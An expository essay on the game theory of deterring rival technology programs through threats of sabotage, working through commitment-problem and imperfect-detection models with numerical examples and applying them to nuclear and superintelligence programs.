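# When the Threat of Sabotage Can Deter a Rival's Technology Program

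## What a threat of sabotage is meant to do, and the game theory it needs

States sometimes try to keep a rival from acquiring a powerful technology by threatening to sabotage the program that would produce it. Sabotage here means any deliberate disruption, from covert interference to an open military strike. The builder is the state whose program would shift power in its favour. The threatener is the state that threatens to disrupt that program if it passes a certain level of capability or activity, called the threshold or red line.

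Timing sets this situation apart from most disputes between states. The builder spends money for months or years on a program that makes it no stronger until it is complete, and during that time the threatener can still act without suffering more harm than it can bear. Once the program is complete, the threatener faces a stronger state, perhaps one it no longer dares to attack, so the threat is useful only before then. The threat succeeds only if the threatener never has to carry it out, since a strike means that deterrence has failed, however much the strike destroys.

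### Why well-informed states can still fight

Why a coming shift of power should lead to violence needs explaining. Wars are expensive, as Fearon (1995) stressed in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, so two rational states should always be able to find a way to divide what they are fighting over that leaves both better off than a war. An explanation of war has to show what keeps them from agreeing on it. Sometimes they fail because each side has private knowledge of its own strength and resolve, and reason to misstate it. Fearon also found an obstacle that remains even when neither side has secrets, which political scientists call a commitment problem. A state that is about to become stronger cannot bind itself not to use its strength later.

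The model in *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006), which builds on Fearon's, can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose two states divide a benefit worth 1 every year, and each values next year's share at 90% of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. If they fought today, the builder would have a 40% chance of winning everything, and the war would destroy a fifth of the value. War is then worth 4.8 to the threatener and 3.2 to the builder. An even split gives each of them 5, so both prefer it to war.

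Now suppose that the builder's program will raise its chance of winning to 80% from next year on. War will then be worth 6.4 to the builder, so it will accept no less than that in peace. If the threatener waits, it can get at most all of this year's benefit, which is 1, plus the remaining 3.6 from next year on, which is worth 3.24 today. That total of 4.24 is less than the 4.8 it can expect from fighting now, so it attacks. Both sides would still do better with the even split than with war. The builder can promise that split, and may even mean it, but both sides know that the builder will break the promise as soon as it can get more.

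A smaller program would cause no war. If it raised the builder's chance of winning only to 55%, the threatener could get as much as 6.04 by waiting. Powell's general result is that fighting follows when the shift of power from one period to the next exceeds the bargaining surplus, the value a war would destroy. Let G, the gain from building, be the discounted value that a finished program transfers from the threatener to the builder, and let C, the cost of attack, be the total value destroyed when the threatener acts, including by retaliation. War then occurs when G exceeds C. In Fearon's version, war occurs more easily because the rising state makes all the demands and the shift has to exceed only the threatener's own costs.

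In these models, the threatener "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown, as Fearon puts it, even if it expects no invasion. He gives the example of 1914, when German and Austrian leaders worried about what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint there, but the promise was hardly worth proposing because a stronger Russia would have had every reason to press harder. Bas and Coe (2012) qualify the point in *Arms Diffusion and War*. In their model, either state may acquire a new weapon at a time neither can predict, and the fear of a later war does become a rational motive for fighting now.

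In a later handbook chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell himself questions how often real shifts in power are large enough to meet his condition. The shift must be very large, and a state that sees one coming can usually spend more on arms to reduce it. Bas and Coe reply, in effect, that this does not work for a few technologies, and that the United States could not have afforded enough conventional arms to offset the Soviet bomb. So the commitment problem probably matters most for technologies that change the balance of power in one step, and those are the programs that threateners talk about sabotaging.

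Fearon also noted that a rising state may want to give up or limit the sources of its new strength, because doing so can spare it an attack. This is hard when the strength comes from economic growth, but a government can decide to stop a weapons program. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts of power come from military investments of this kind. They find that when the investment is perfectly visible, the threat of a preventive war deters it and peace prevails. Under the right conditions, then, the danger that leads to war in Powell's model can keep a state from starting a weapons program.

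### A small game tree

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and one simple game contains most of the ideas needed to explain when a threat of sabotage can deter. The builder moves first and either builds or refrains. If it builds, the threatener sees this and either attacks or lets the program finish. Let G be 10, the cost of building, k, be 6, and the cost of attack, C, be 4, split equally between the two sides.

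| Course of play | Builder's payoff | Threatener's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The builder refrains | 0 | 0 |
| The builder builds, the threatener lets it finish | 4 (G minus k) | −10 (minus G) |
| The builder builds, the threatener attacks | −8 (minus k, minus half of C) | −2 (minus half of C) |

The way to solve such a game is backward induction, which *Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) describes as finding the best choice at the last move, then working back with that choice taken as given. The threatener moves last. If the builder has built, the threatener loses 2 by attacking and 10 by standing aside, so attacking is its best reply, meaning its best choice given what the other side has done. The builder foresees this and refrains, because building would leave it with −8 and refraining with 0. The two plans form an equilibrium because each is a best reply to the other, so neither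 side gains by changing its plan alone.

If C rises to 30, again shared equally, perhaps because the builder can retaliate, the threatener loses 15 by attacking and only 10 by standing aside. It will therefore let the program finish, and the builder, knowing this, builds and gains 4. The threatener can still announce that it will attack. If the builder believed the announcement, it would refrain, and that pair of plans would also pass the simple test for an equilibrium, because the threatener loses nothing by making a threat it never has to carry out. But the equilibrium rests on a threat that the threatener would not want to carry out if the builder went ahead. Reinhard Selten shared the 1994 economics prize for a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which a threat counts only if carrying it out would be the threatener's best choice at that point. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* credited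 him with sharpening predictions by excluding such empty threats.

The threatener weighs only its own half of C because the game tree leaves out bargaining. If the builder could offer concessions in exchange for peace, the whole of C would matter, as in Powell's condition, because the two sides could divide everything that peace saves.

In the tree, the threatener also sees what the builder does. If it cannot see this, C stays at 4, and each side loses 2 when the threatener attacks a state that is not building, then no fixed pair of plans is stable. If the threatener always attacked, the builder would not build, so there would be nothing to attack. But if it never attacked, the builder would build, and the threatener would do better to attack. The only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, where each side acts unpredictably, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options.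 With these numbers, the builder builds 20% of the time and the threatener attacks 40% of the time. Because the threatener attacks without knowing whether the other state is building, four out of five attacks are mistaken, meaning that they fall on a state that was not building.

In practice a threatener has some intelligence and revises its beliefs as reports come in. Suppose it starts from a 20% chance that the builder is building. Suppose also that a signal, such as unusual construction at a remote site, appears 80% of the time when there is a program and 10% of the time when there is none. Out of 100 such situations, 16 have both a program and the signal, and 8 have the signal without a program. Seeing the signal should therefore raise the threatener's belief to 16 out of 24, or two in three. That is far above the 20% at which attacking becomes worthwhile in this example, so it attacks,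 and one time in three it is wrong. If no signal appears, the belief falls to about 5% and the threatener holds back. The builder can work this out too and will change how often it builds and how well it hides, so the starting 20% also needs to be explained.

### Preventive and preemptive attack

Everything so far concerns preventive attacks, which a state makes to stop a future shift of power. A state makes a preemptive attack because it expects the other side to strike soon. According to *Striking First* (2006), a RAND study for the US Air Force, the preemptor wants to strike first rather than second, while the preventer wants to fight sooner rather than later. RAND's standard example of preemption is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, and its classic example of prevention is Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear facility. Under international law, a truly preemptive attack counts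 as self-defence, but a preventive one usually does not.

Governments and commentators often confuse preemption with prevention. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 used "preemption" for attacks on threats that were not yet imminent. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's commitment problem to a state close to superintelligence and uses the term "pre-emptive war", though the danger it describes is mostly preventive. A single war can also involve both motives. Bas and Coe think Egyptian worries about Israel's nuclear program helped cause the 1967 war, which would mean that the textbook case of preemption was partly preventive.

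Fearon explains preemption with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers living in peace to an open gunfight. With no sheriff in town, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone. States face the same problem when attacking first improves their odds of winning so much that the gain exceeds both sides' combined costs of war. No peaceful settlement is then self-enforcing. Powell showed that this is the commitment problem over a shorter time frame, because a state that keeps negotiating instead of attacking gives its opponent the chance to strike first. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages are often this large. He noted that even in July 1914, the leaders who believed most firmly in striking first had lived at peace for years with the same armies.

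A threat of sabotage can cause the motives for preventive and preemptive attack to reinforce each other. A builder that expects a preventive attack has a reason to strike the threatener's forces first, and a threatener that expects that strike has a reason to attack sooner.

### Deterring a program and deterring the use of a weapon

Under mutual assured destruction, the most familiar kind of deterrence, each side threatens to answer a nuclear attack in kind. Nobody can overlook such an attack, and the response comes after the damage is done. A threatener that wants to stop a program has to act earlier, based on its judgment of how far the work has come and what the finished product would do, and it can be wrong about both. A program also has no single moment that corresponds to a launch, so the threatener has to pick a threshold in a gradual process and get the builder to understand where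 it lies.

A threat to sabotage a program is in one respect easier to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation. A state that has already suffered a nuclear attack gains little by retaliating, and strategists have long worried about why it would. A state that disrupts a rival's program in time keeps what it was afraid of losing. But Levy points out in *Preventive War* that if the target can rebuild within a few years, the benefit of a strike may be too short-lived to justify the risk.

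Nearly all the historical evidence comes from nuclear programs. In June 1946 President Truman wrote a private note about dropping an atomic bomb on Stalin, but the United States did nothing to stop the Soviet program, which tested a bomb in 1949. Bas and Coe attribute this restraint partly to a belief that the Soviets would need much longer. The United States later considered attacking China's program in the early 1960s and North Korea's facilities in 1994, but attacked neither. Israel attacked facilities in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Iran's nuclear program has since faced both covert sabotage and open strikes.

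The newer case is artificial intelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed that rival powers deter one another from bids for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, by threatening to sabotage any project that comes too close. They named this condition mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and held that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. In their account, a rival has reason to fear such a project because the builder might succeed and gain lasting dominance over everyone else, or might lose control of its system and endanger all states, including itself. The simple tree above does not allow for the second outcome, in which the threatener loses a great deal and the builder gains nothing.

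### Four questions

Whether a threat of sabotage keeps the peace, in either field, depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Can the program be seen? What matters is the detection probability, p, the chance that the threatener learns of a forbidden program in time to stop it.
2. Would the threatener carry out the threat? That depends on G and C, and also on durability, N, the number of periods for which an attack keeps the builder from trying again.
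3. Does stopping pay for the builder? It must do better by giving up the program than by hiding it, and it must believe that a state which stops will not be attacked or exploited anyway.
4. Does striking first pay? If either side gains enough from the first blow, a crisis can end in war even though both would rather have left things as they were.

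## When a program that can be seen is deterred

The small game tree above used invented payoffs. In Debs and Monteiro's game, the payoffs come from bargaining between the two states, so one can calculate how large a program has to be before a threat to stop it becomes believable. Their paper is mostly about programs that may stay hidden, but it builds on the simpler case in which the threatener sees everything.

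### The moves

Two states divide a benefit worth 1 in each of two periods. In the first period the builder decides whether to invest in a program, at a cost of k. The threatener then receives a signal about that decision, which for now is always correct. It can attack or offer the builder a share of the benefit, which the builder accepts or rejects. The investment takes one period to pay off. If no attack interrupts it, the builder enters the second period stronger and the threatener has to make a better offer. An attack in the first period destroys the program and leaves the builder no time to start another.

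What the builder can demand depends on what it could get by fighting. Debs and Monteiro label the builder T, for target, and the threatener D. The builder's expected payoff from a war in one period is wT(0) at its present strength and wT(1) once the program is complete. The threatener's payoff from a war at the builder's present strength is wD(0). These payoffs exclude what the war destroys, so wT(0) and wD(0) add up to less than 1. The difference is the cost of attack, C = 1 − wT(0) − wD(0).

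The threatener makes all the offers and never offers more than it must, so it gives the builder wT(0) while the builder is weak and wT(1) once the builder is strong. A finished program moves wT(1) − wT(0) from the threatener to the builder in the second period. Both states discount second-period payoffs by a factor δ, between 0 and 1, so the gain from building is G = δ[wT(1) − wT(0)].

### When the threat is believable

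Suppose the threatener knows the builder has invested. If it lets the program finish, it keeps 1 − wT(0) now and 1 − wT(1) later. If it attacks, it gets only wD(0) now but keeps 1 − wT(0) later, because the builder is still weak. Attacking therefore lowers its first-period payoff by 1 − wT(0) − wD(0), which is C, and raises its discounted second-period payoff by δ[wT(1) − wT(0)], which is G. It attacks only if G exceeds C, which is the credibility condition.

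The threatener bears all of C here, even though C includes the destruction on both sides. In peace, the threatener would have given the builder no more than the builder could get by fighting, so the attack leaves the builder's first-period payoff unchanged.

The builder works this out before it invests. If it expects no attack, it would pay k and gain G, so building is worthwhile only if G exceeds k. If it expects an attack, it would pay k and gain nothing, so it doesn't build, however small k is. This is a very pure form of deterrence by denial, because the builder loses only its investment if it is attacked.

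When the threatener sees everything, the builder never starts a program with G below k, because it is not worth the money. If G is above k but no larger than C, the builder goes ahead and the threatener lets it finish. If G exceeds both k and C, the builder refrains because it knows the threatener would attack. The threatener does not attack in any of these cases.

### A worked example

Let wT(0) be 0.2, wT(1) 0.6, wD(0) 0.6, δ 0.9 and k 0.1. Then G is 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36, and C is 1 − 0.2 − 0.6, or 0.2. The figures in the table are totals over both periods.

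| Course of play | Builder's payoff | Threatener's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The builder refrains | 0.2 + 0.18 = 0.38 | 0.8 + 0.72 = 1.52 |
| The builder builds, the threatener lets it finish | −0.1 + 0.2 + 0.54 = 0.64 | 0.8 + 0.36 = 1.16 |
| The builder builds, the threatener attacks | −0.1 + 0.2 + 0.18 = 0.28 | 0.6 + 0.72 = 1.32 |

If the builder invests, the threatener would attack, because it gets 1.32 by attacking and 1.16 by standing aside. That would leave the builder with 0.28, less than the 0.38 it gets by refraining, so the builder refrains. The threatener then gets 1.52, its best result in the table, without attacking. The peace terms are the ones that suit the threatener best, since the builder gets only what it could have had by fighting in each period.

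If a smaller program raised the builder's war payoff from 0.2 to only 0.4, G would be 0.18. That is more than the program costs but less than an attack would destroy, so the builder would build and the threatener would tolerate it. If the program raised the war payoff only to 0.3, G would be 0.09 and the program would not be worth building.

If war becomes more destructive in the large-program case, so that wD(0) falls from 0.6 to 0.4, C rises to 0.4, which is above G. An attack would now bring the threatener 0.4 + 0.72, or 1.12, which is less than the 1.16 it gets by letting the program finish. The builder knows this, builds, and ends up with 0.64. The threatener gets 0.36 less than when its threat worked. Peace holds whether C is 0.2 or 0.4, but the threat stops the program only when C is 0.2, and the builder grows stronger when C is 0.4. So a long peace between two rivals is not, by itself,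 evidence that a threat of sabotage has worked.

The middle range, where programs are worth building but not worth attacking, also gives a builder a reason to grow in small steps. Powell describes Fearon's model of two states bargaining over territory that is a source of military strength. As long as each gain shifts power only slightly, the state losing territory concedes every time and the two never fight. Fighting can begin when a single gain shifts power sharply, as control of a mountain pass might.

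### The same inequality, with the opposite result

Powell's condition for war, that G exceeds C, keeps the peace in Debs and Monteiro's game because the builder decides whether the shift happens. In the example, if the investment has already been made, the threatener attacks because 1.32 is more than 1.16. If the builder moves first, it can foresee that attack and avoid it by not investing. Large shifts, which are the most dangerous kind when nobody can stop them, are therefore the easiest to deter when the builder can choose not to invest.

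The result also depends on who makes the offers. Powell allows a rising state to buy time by handing over everything it has in the current period. If the builder in the example could do that, it could invest and offer the threatener 0.16 out of its first-period share of 0.2. The threatener would get 1.32 whether it accepted or attacked, so it would have no reason to attack. The builder would finish with 0.48, more than the 0.38 it gets by refraining. The threat would still be believable, but it would bring the threatener compensation instead of stopping the program. Debs and Monteiro's result is therefore most reliable where the builder has little to offer that the threatener wants.

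### When the threatener's loss differs from the builder's gain

Debs and Monteiro assume that the two states are dividing a fixed benefit, so whatever the builder gains, the threatener loses. Real programs need not work this way. Let L be the discounted loss that a finished program would cause the threatener. Building is still worthwhile only if G exceeds k, but the credibility condition becomes L > C, so the threatener's decision no longer depends on the builder's gain.

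L can be smaller than G if the program creates new wealth, or if the threatener expects to have the same technology soon. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper on artificial superintelligence (ASI) by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, assumes for simplicity that the United States is the builder and China the threatener. It counts China's confidence that it can catch up quickly as a reason to doubt that China would attack. Impatience also lowers L. If the threatener's leaders discount the second period at 0.45 instead of 0.9, perhaps because they expect to be out of office by then, L falls to 0.18. This is below the original C of 0.2, so the builder can go ahead with a program worth 0.36 to it.

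L can also be much larger than G. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss the fear that the United States would use powerful AI to undermine its rivals' survival, which they call "trampling". A government that feared trampling might risk even nuclear war to prevent it. The builder might gain far less from trampling a rival than the rival would lose. Delaney points out that even a state certain of winning could lose more than it gained by overpowering its rival, for example by diverting resources from its own rapid growth.

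In the example, the threatener can lose at most its whole second-period share, which is worth 0.72 today. The threat failed when C was 0.4 and L was only 0.36. With the same C, a threatener that was certain of losing everything would attack. If it thinks it will lose either everything or nothing, it will attack once it puts the chance of losing everything above about 56%, since 0.56 × 0.72 is roughly 0.4.

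This is why Patell and Guest think a policy of restraint could help even if nobody can make a fully binding promise. They list three things a rival might doubt: that a decisive advantage is technically possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use one to trample others. The more a rival doubts any of these, the lower its L, and the less reassurance it takes to bring L below C. But lowering L also weakens the threat of sabotage. A builder that persuades its rival there is little to fear can finish its program without being sabotaged, so a threatener that wants the program stopped will be suspicious of the reassurance.

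Analysts disagree about how large L is for AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to end mutual vulnerability to nuclear weapons, because a disarming strike would be extremely complex, nobody could test it realistically beforehand, and the defender could respond with measures such as decoys. If he is right, a threatener that keeps a sound nuclear force has less to lose than many people fear. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe, and that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were impossible. Delaney's personal estimate is that there is about a 70% chance China will expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to disempower it almost totally.

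The builder also has to know how much the threatener expects to lose. Suppose C is 0.4 and the builder thinks L is 0.36, but the threatener is convinced that L is 0.72. The builder will start the program, expecting the threatener to tolerate it, and the threatener will attack, even though both can see the program. The peaceful result also requires them to share an understanding of the payoffs, which is difficult for a technology that does not exist yet.

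### Attacks that may fail

In the game, an attack always ends the program. If an attack worked only some of the time, the threatener would still incur C but would avoid only part of L on average. It would attack if the chance of success multiplied by L exceeded C. With the original numbers, where L is 0.36 and C is 0.2, the chance of success would have to be above about 56%.

The builder now has some chance of finishing the program despite an attack, so it will build if the chance that the attack fails, multiplied by G, exceeds k. With G at 0.36 and k at 0.1, an attack has to succeed at least 72% of the time to deter it. If the success rate is between 56% and 72%, the builder builds and the threatener attacks, even though neither is misinformed or mistaken. At 65%, for instance, the threatener expects about 1.19 from attacking and 1.16 from standing aside, while the builder expects about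 0.41 from building and 0.38 from refraining.

The cost of building matters in this version, although it didn't when attacks were certain to succeed. If k were 0.02 instead of 0.1, building would be cheap enough that the builder would refrain only if attacks worked more than 94% of the time.

This is a serious problem for threats against AI projects because, according to Delaney, the United States might be able to continue in hardened or dispersed facilities after an attack. But Delaney also notes that the necessary computing power is currently very concentrated, and that protecting it would take money and time, during which a rival might catch up. In the game, protection raises k and lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, so it does not always make building more attractive. Even a successful attack may stop the program only for a while, which matters once the builder can try again.

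### More than two states

Adding states can make a threat stronger or weaker. With several threateners, the builder has to refrain if even one of them would lose more from the program than from attacking it. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack an American project, because it has less hope of competing in AI itself. But each threatener may wait for another to attack and take the losses. Stopping one program is also worth less if a third state is about to finish its own. Suppose that in the example a third state's program would take half of the 0.36 from the threatener in any case. Attacking the builder then saves only 0.18, which is less than the original C of 0.2, so the threat fails.

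A program may also involve more than one actor. In the United States, private companies do most of the work on advanced AI, while the state would suffer much of the harm from a foreign attack. A company that does not bear that harm has less reason to hold back, unless its government forces it to. A rival may not distinguish between the company and the state. Patell and Guest cite research by Xiao on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go at superhuman strength. It was built by DeepMind, which is owned by Google's parent company. The Chinese researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

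### Programs that endanger both sides

A finished nuclear weapon mostly does what its owner wants, but a superintelligent system might not, as Hendrycks and colleagues warned. The danger of losing control can make the threatener willing to act even when it is too small to stop the builder. If it adds an expected loss of 0.1 for each side, the builder's net gain from an unopposed program falls from 0.26 to 0.16, so the builder still wants to build. The threatener's loss rises from 0.36 to 0.46, so with C at 0.4, the threat now succeeds where it failed before.

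This calculation assumes that the danger goes away if the builder stops. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, analyses a race in which the danger remains because the rival is racing too. Suppose again that a deployed system brings everyone an expected loss of 0.1, and that each side is sure the other will deploy if it holds back. Each side then faces the same expected loss whether it deploys first or holds back, but gets the prize only by deploying first. The size of the danger therefore has no effect on the decision. A greater danger only makes the outcome worse, and Tan finds that it widens the range of conditions in which rational rivals deploy at an expected loss.

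Other race models offer more hope of cooperation. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which two states can settle into stable cooperation if the harm from losing control outweighs the advantage of being first. The states in that model choose before the race begins, while those in Tan's are already racing and treat each other's progress as given. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, suggests that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and loss of control to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

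The disagreement is about what happens if one side stops. In Tan's race, the players choose when to deploy and cannot stop each other. If each could reliably disrupt the other's program, one side could hold back without the rival deploying anyway, and the size of the catastrophe would again affect the decision. But the credibility condition would have to hold for both sides, with each losing more from the other's success than from an attack to prevent it.

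In all these variants, the threatener knows that there is a program. Debs and Monteiro prove that in their basic game, peace holds even without that knowledge as long as G is smaller than at least one of k and C. If G exceeds both, a builder with some chance of going unseen may start a program.

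## What happens when the program may go unseen

A builder that can hide its program has to weigh what the finished program is worth against the chance that the threatener learns of it in time. In the full version of their game, Debs and Monteiro drop the assumption that the threatener's signal is always correct. If the builder has invested, the signal reveals the program with probability p. The threatener sees nothing if the signal misses the program or if there is no program, so only a positive signal is conclusive. In practice, p depends on satellites, informants and inspectors, and a long program gives a rival several chances to notice it, but the model takes p as a single given number.

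### How good detection has to be

Suppose the threatener attacks only when it has proof. A builder that invests pays k whatever happens. With probability p an attack ends the program and the builder has wasted its money. With probability 1 − p the program finishes and the builder gains G. Investing is not worthwhile if

(1 − p)G ≤ k.

In the base example, G is 0.36, k is 0.1 and C is 0.2, so the detection condition requires p, the probability of detection, to be at least 1 − 0.1/0.36, or about 0.72. Above that level the builder refrains and the threatener never attacks, just as when the threatener could see every program. Deterrence therefore still works in this example if intelligence misses a quarter of all programs.

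Attacks on a visible program needed the same 72% success rate, because a program that nobody noticed is worth as much to the builder as one that survived an attack. If the threatener could fail either to detect a program or to stop it, its overall chance of success is the probability of detection multiplied by the probability that an attack works. A threatener that would detect 80% of programs and stop 90% of those it attacked would stop 72.0% overall, just short of the 72.2% it needs.

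Large programs, the easiest to deter when the threatener can see them, become the hardest to deter when it might not, because a larger gain is worth pursuing even with a smaller chance of going undetected. If G doubled to 0.72, p would have to reach 0.86. Cheap programs are also hard to deter. With k at 0.02, the threatener would need to detect 94% of them. Debs and Monteiro also solve a version of the game with no final period, in which a finished program keeps producing benefits. With the other numbers unchanged, G rises to 3.6 and the required detection probability to about 0.97. Deterring a program that would bring a lasting advantage therefore requires near-perfect detection, unless the technology is very expensive to build.

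### When detection falls short

Now let p be 0.5. A builder that expects an attack only if the signal reveals its program has an even chance of gaining 0.36. That is worth 0.18 on average, more than the 0.1 it must invest, so it invests. But if the threatener knows that the builder always invests, it should attack even when the signal reveals nothing, because that means only that the signal missed the program. If the threatener always attacks, the builder stops investing and the attacks become pointless, as in the small game tree when the threatener could see nothing. Neither side can settle on one predictable course, so the only equilibrium is again in mixed strategies.

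The threatener always attacks when it has proof. When it has no proof, it must hold back just often enough that the builder gains nothing on average by investing. If it holds back with probability r, the builder is indifferent when (1 − p)rG = k, which gives r = 0.1/0.18, or about 0.56. The threatener therefore attacks about 44% of the time when it has no proof.

The builder, for its part, must invest just often enough to leave the threatener unsure what to do after silence. An attack costs the threatener C and saves it G if there is a program, so the threatener is indifferent when it puts the chance of a hidden program at C/G, or 56%. Let q be the probability that the builder invests. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a program after silence is q(1 − p)/(1 − qp). Setting this equal to C/G gives

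q = 1/[p + (1 − p)G/C],

which is 1/1.4, or about 0.71.

In this equilibrium, the threatener attacks 64% of the time, and about 20% of its attacks are mistaken. Every mistaken attack happens without a positive signal, since a positive signal is never wrong. The probabilities are more naturally read as each side's uncertainty about the other's decision, which depends on details it cannot observe, than as deliberate randomizing.

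The same formulas give the results for other levels of detection.

| Detection probability | Builder invests | Threatener attacks | Share of attacks that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 72% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 61% | 70% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 64% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 81% | 60% | 2% |
| 0.73 or more | 0 | 0 | none |

Debs and Monteiro prove that better detection makes both war and mistaken war less likely. But the gains are very uneven. As detection improves from 0 to 0.7, the chance of an attack falls only from 72% to 60%. Just above 0.72, it drops to zero. The builder also invests more often as detection improves from 0 to 0.7, because finding nothing becomes more reassuring and the threatener will attack after finding nothing only if it still expects plenty of hidden programs. The threatener's average payoff stays at 1.32 up to the critical level of detection, then jumps to 1.52. A threatener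 that improves its intelligence from poor to fairly good may therefore gain little.

Making the program cheaper leads the threatener to attack more often but doesn't change how often the builder invests, since k does not appear in the formula for q. If k fell from 0.1 to 0.05 with p still at 0.5, the threatener would attack 82% of the time. Lowering the cost of attacking mainly makes attacks less accurate, because a threatener that expects an easy war needs less evidence to start one. If C fell from 0.2 to 0.1, the builder would invest only 43% of the time and the threatener's attack rate would fall slightly, to 57%, but 44% of its attacks would be mistaken.

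### False alarms and the choice to open up

In Debs and Monteiro's model, the signal never indicates a program that doesn't exist. Real intelligence does produce such false alarms, and a suspected state can sometimes clear itself by letting inspectors in. Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017) add both possibilities in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*. Their threatener receives either an alarm or an all-clear, which is correct with probability α whether or not the builder is building. A builder that has refrained can prove it by opening its facilities, but doing so brings some harm, such as lost prestige at home or exposed weakness abroad. Some builders would rather open their facilities than be attacked, while others would lose so much by opening that they would rather be bombed, and the threatener does not know which kind it faces.

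The payoffs below come from the paper's numerical example, on a scale where each side's best result is 1 and its worst is 0. Here w1 and r1 are the builder's payoffs when it refrains without opening.

| Course of play | Builder's payoff | Threatener's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The builder builds, the threatener holds back | 1 | 0 |
| The builder builds, the threatener attacks | 0 | 0.7 |
| The builder refrains, the threatener holds back | 0.15 (w1) | 1 |
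| The builder refrains, the threatener attacks | 0.1 (r1) | 0.2 |
| The builder refrains and opens its facilities | 0.15 minus the cost of opening | 1 |

This is a builder that badly wants the bomb and gets little from any other outcome. What the threatener should do depends on whether its intelligence is good enough to deter such a state without help. Suppose it attacks after every alarm and never after an all-clear. A builder that builds then escapes with probability 1 − α, so it expects 1 − α. One that refrains and stays closed expects αw1 + (1 − α)r1. The two are equal when α is

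(1 − r1)/(1 − r1 + w1),

the critical accuracy, which is 0.857 in the example.

When intelligence falls below the critical accuracy, building is still worthwhile if the threatener attacks only after alarms. To make building riskier, the threatener attacks after every alarm and sometimes after an all-clear. Jelnov and colleagues call this the aggressive equilibrium. Above the critical accuracy, attacking after every alarm would deter the builder completely. But then every alarm would be false, and the threatener would not want to act on it. In the resulting cautious equilibrium, the threatener never attacks after an all-clear and sometimes ignores an alarm. A builder that is reasonably content without the bomb (w1 + r1 ≥ 1) faces only the cautious equilibrium, however poor the intelligence.

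In the example, the intelligence is right 80% of the time and there is a 90% chance that the builder has a high cost of opening. A low-cost builder, for which opening costs 0.015, opens and is not attacked. A high-cost builder builds 82% of the time. Overall, the threatener attacks with probability 0.73. Even when a state has built nothing, has stayed closed, and has been correctly cleared by the threatener's intelligence, the threatener attacks it 37.5% of the time, a result Jelnov and colleagues call disturbing. The threatener does this because an all-clear may be wrong, and because holding back after every all-clear would encourage building.

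Two numbers in the printed example are wrong. The paper gives the critical accuracy as 0.818 and the highest cost at which a builder would open as 0.333, but its own formulas give 0.857 and 0.025. The cost limit can't be 0.333, because in this example the difference between peace and an attack is only 0.05 for a state that has refrained. The conclusion still holds, because the example's accuracy of 0.8 and cost of 0.015 are below both the printed and the corrected values.

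Under these formulas, a modest rise in the accuracy of intelligence, from 0.8 to 0.9, takes it past the critical level. The chance that the builder builds falls from 74% to 11%, and the chance of an attack falls from 73% to 18%. The threatener's expected payoff rises from 0.65 to 0.89. A high-cost builder's payoff also rises, from 0.125 to 0.145, because it gains more from refraining being safer than it loses from hiding being harder. Jelnov and colleagues conclude that a builder may even want to help its enemy spy on it, for instance through leaks.

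Better intelligence also has two drawbacks in this example. When accuracy is 0.9, the low-cost builder stops opening its facilities, because staying closed is now safe enough that opening is not worth even 0.015. And 47% of the remaining attacks are mistaken, up from 11%, because the threatener now attacks only after alarms, and so few states are building that almost half of all alarms are false. In Debs and Monteiro's game, by contrast, better detection always reduces the share of attacks that are mistaken. A high share of mistaken attacks is therefore poor evidence of bad intelligence unless one also knows how rare attacks have become.

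In both models, each side knows how accurate the intelligence is. If a threatener instead believes the accuracy is 0.9 when it is 0.8, it will be more cautious than it should be. A builder that underestimates how accurate its enemy's intelligence is will build when it would do better not to.

### When doubt protects the builder

Doubt about a program can invite attack, but some states have cultivated it on purpose. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, show why this can be sensible. In their model, a small power may have acquired advanced weapons and can refuse inspections. The big power facing it may be a dove that never attacks, a hawk that always does, or an opportunist. The opportunist attacks a state it knows is unarmed, but an armed state deters it unless it thinks the regime is "crazy" and might share the weapons with terrorists.

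Inspections can make matters worse in this model, even though they are cheap and never wrong. If everyone can see what the small power has, being unarmed is dangerous, so in the cases that Baliga and Sjöström concentrate on it always tries to arm. If it hides its capabilities, an opportunist may leave it alone for fear that it is armed, so it has less need to buy weapons. When weapons are expensive enough, ambiguity reduces arming so much that every type of big power is better off without inspections. When weapons are cheap, the small power arms nearly as often as it would under inspection, and opportunists would rather know whether it is armed. The small power can also lose from ambiguity, because some opportunists will attack it by mistake when it is armed.

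The two papers reach opposite results because their attackers want to strike under opposite conditions. The threatener in Jelnov and colleagues' paper wants to attack if a state has a bomb, or nearly has one, and believes it can destroy the bomb, whereas the opportunist in Baliga and Sjöström's paper wants to attack if the state has no bomb. Doubt about whether a state already has a usable weapon can therefore protect it, but doubt about whether it is partway to building one gives a rival a reason to strike. Jelnov and colleagues' case fits a threat to sabotage an unfinished program, at least until the threatener begins to suspect that it is too late.

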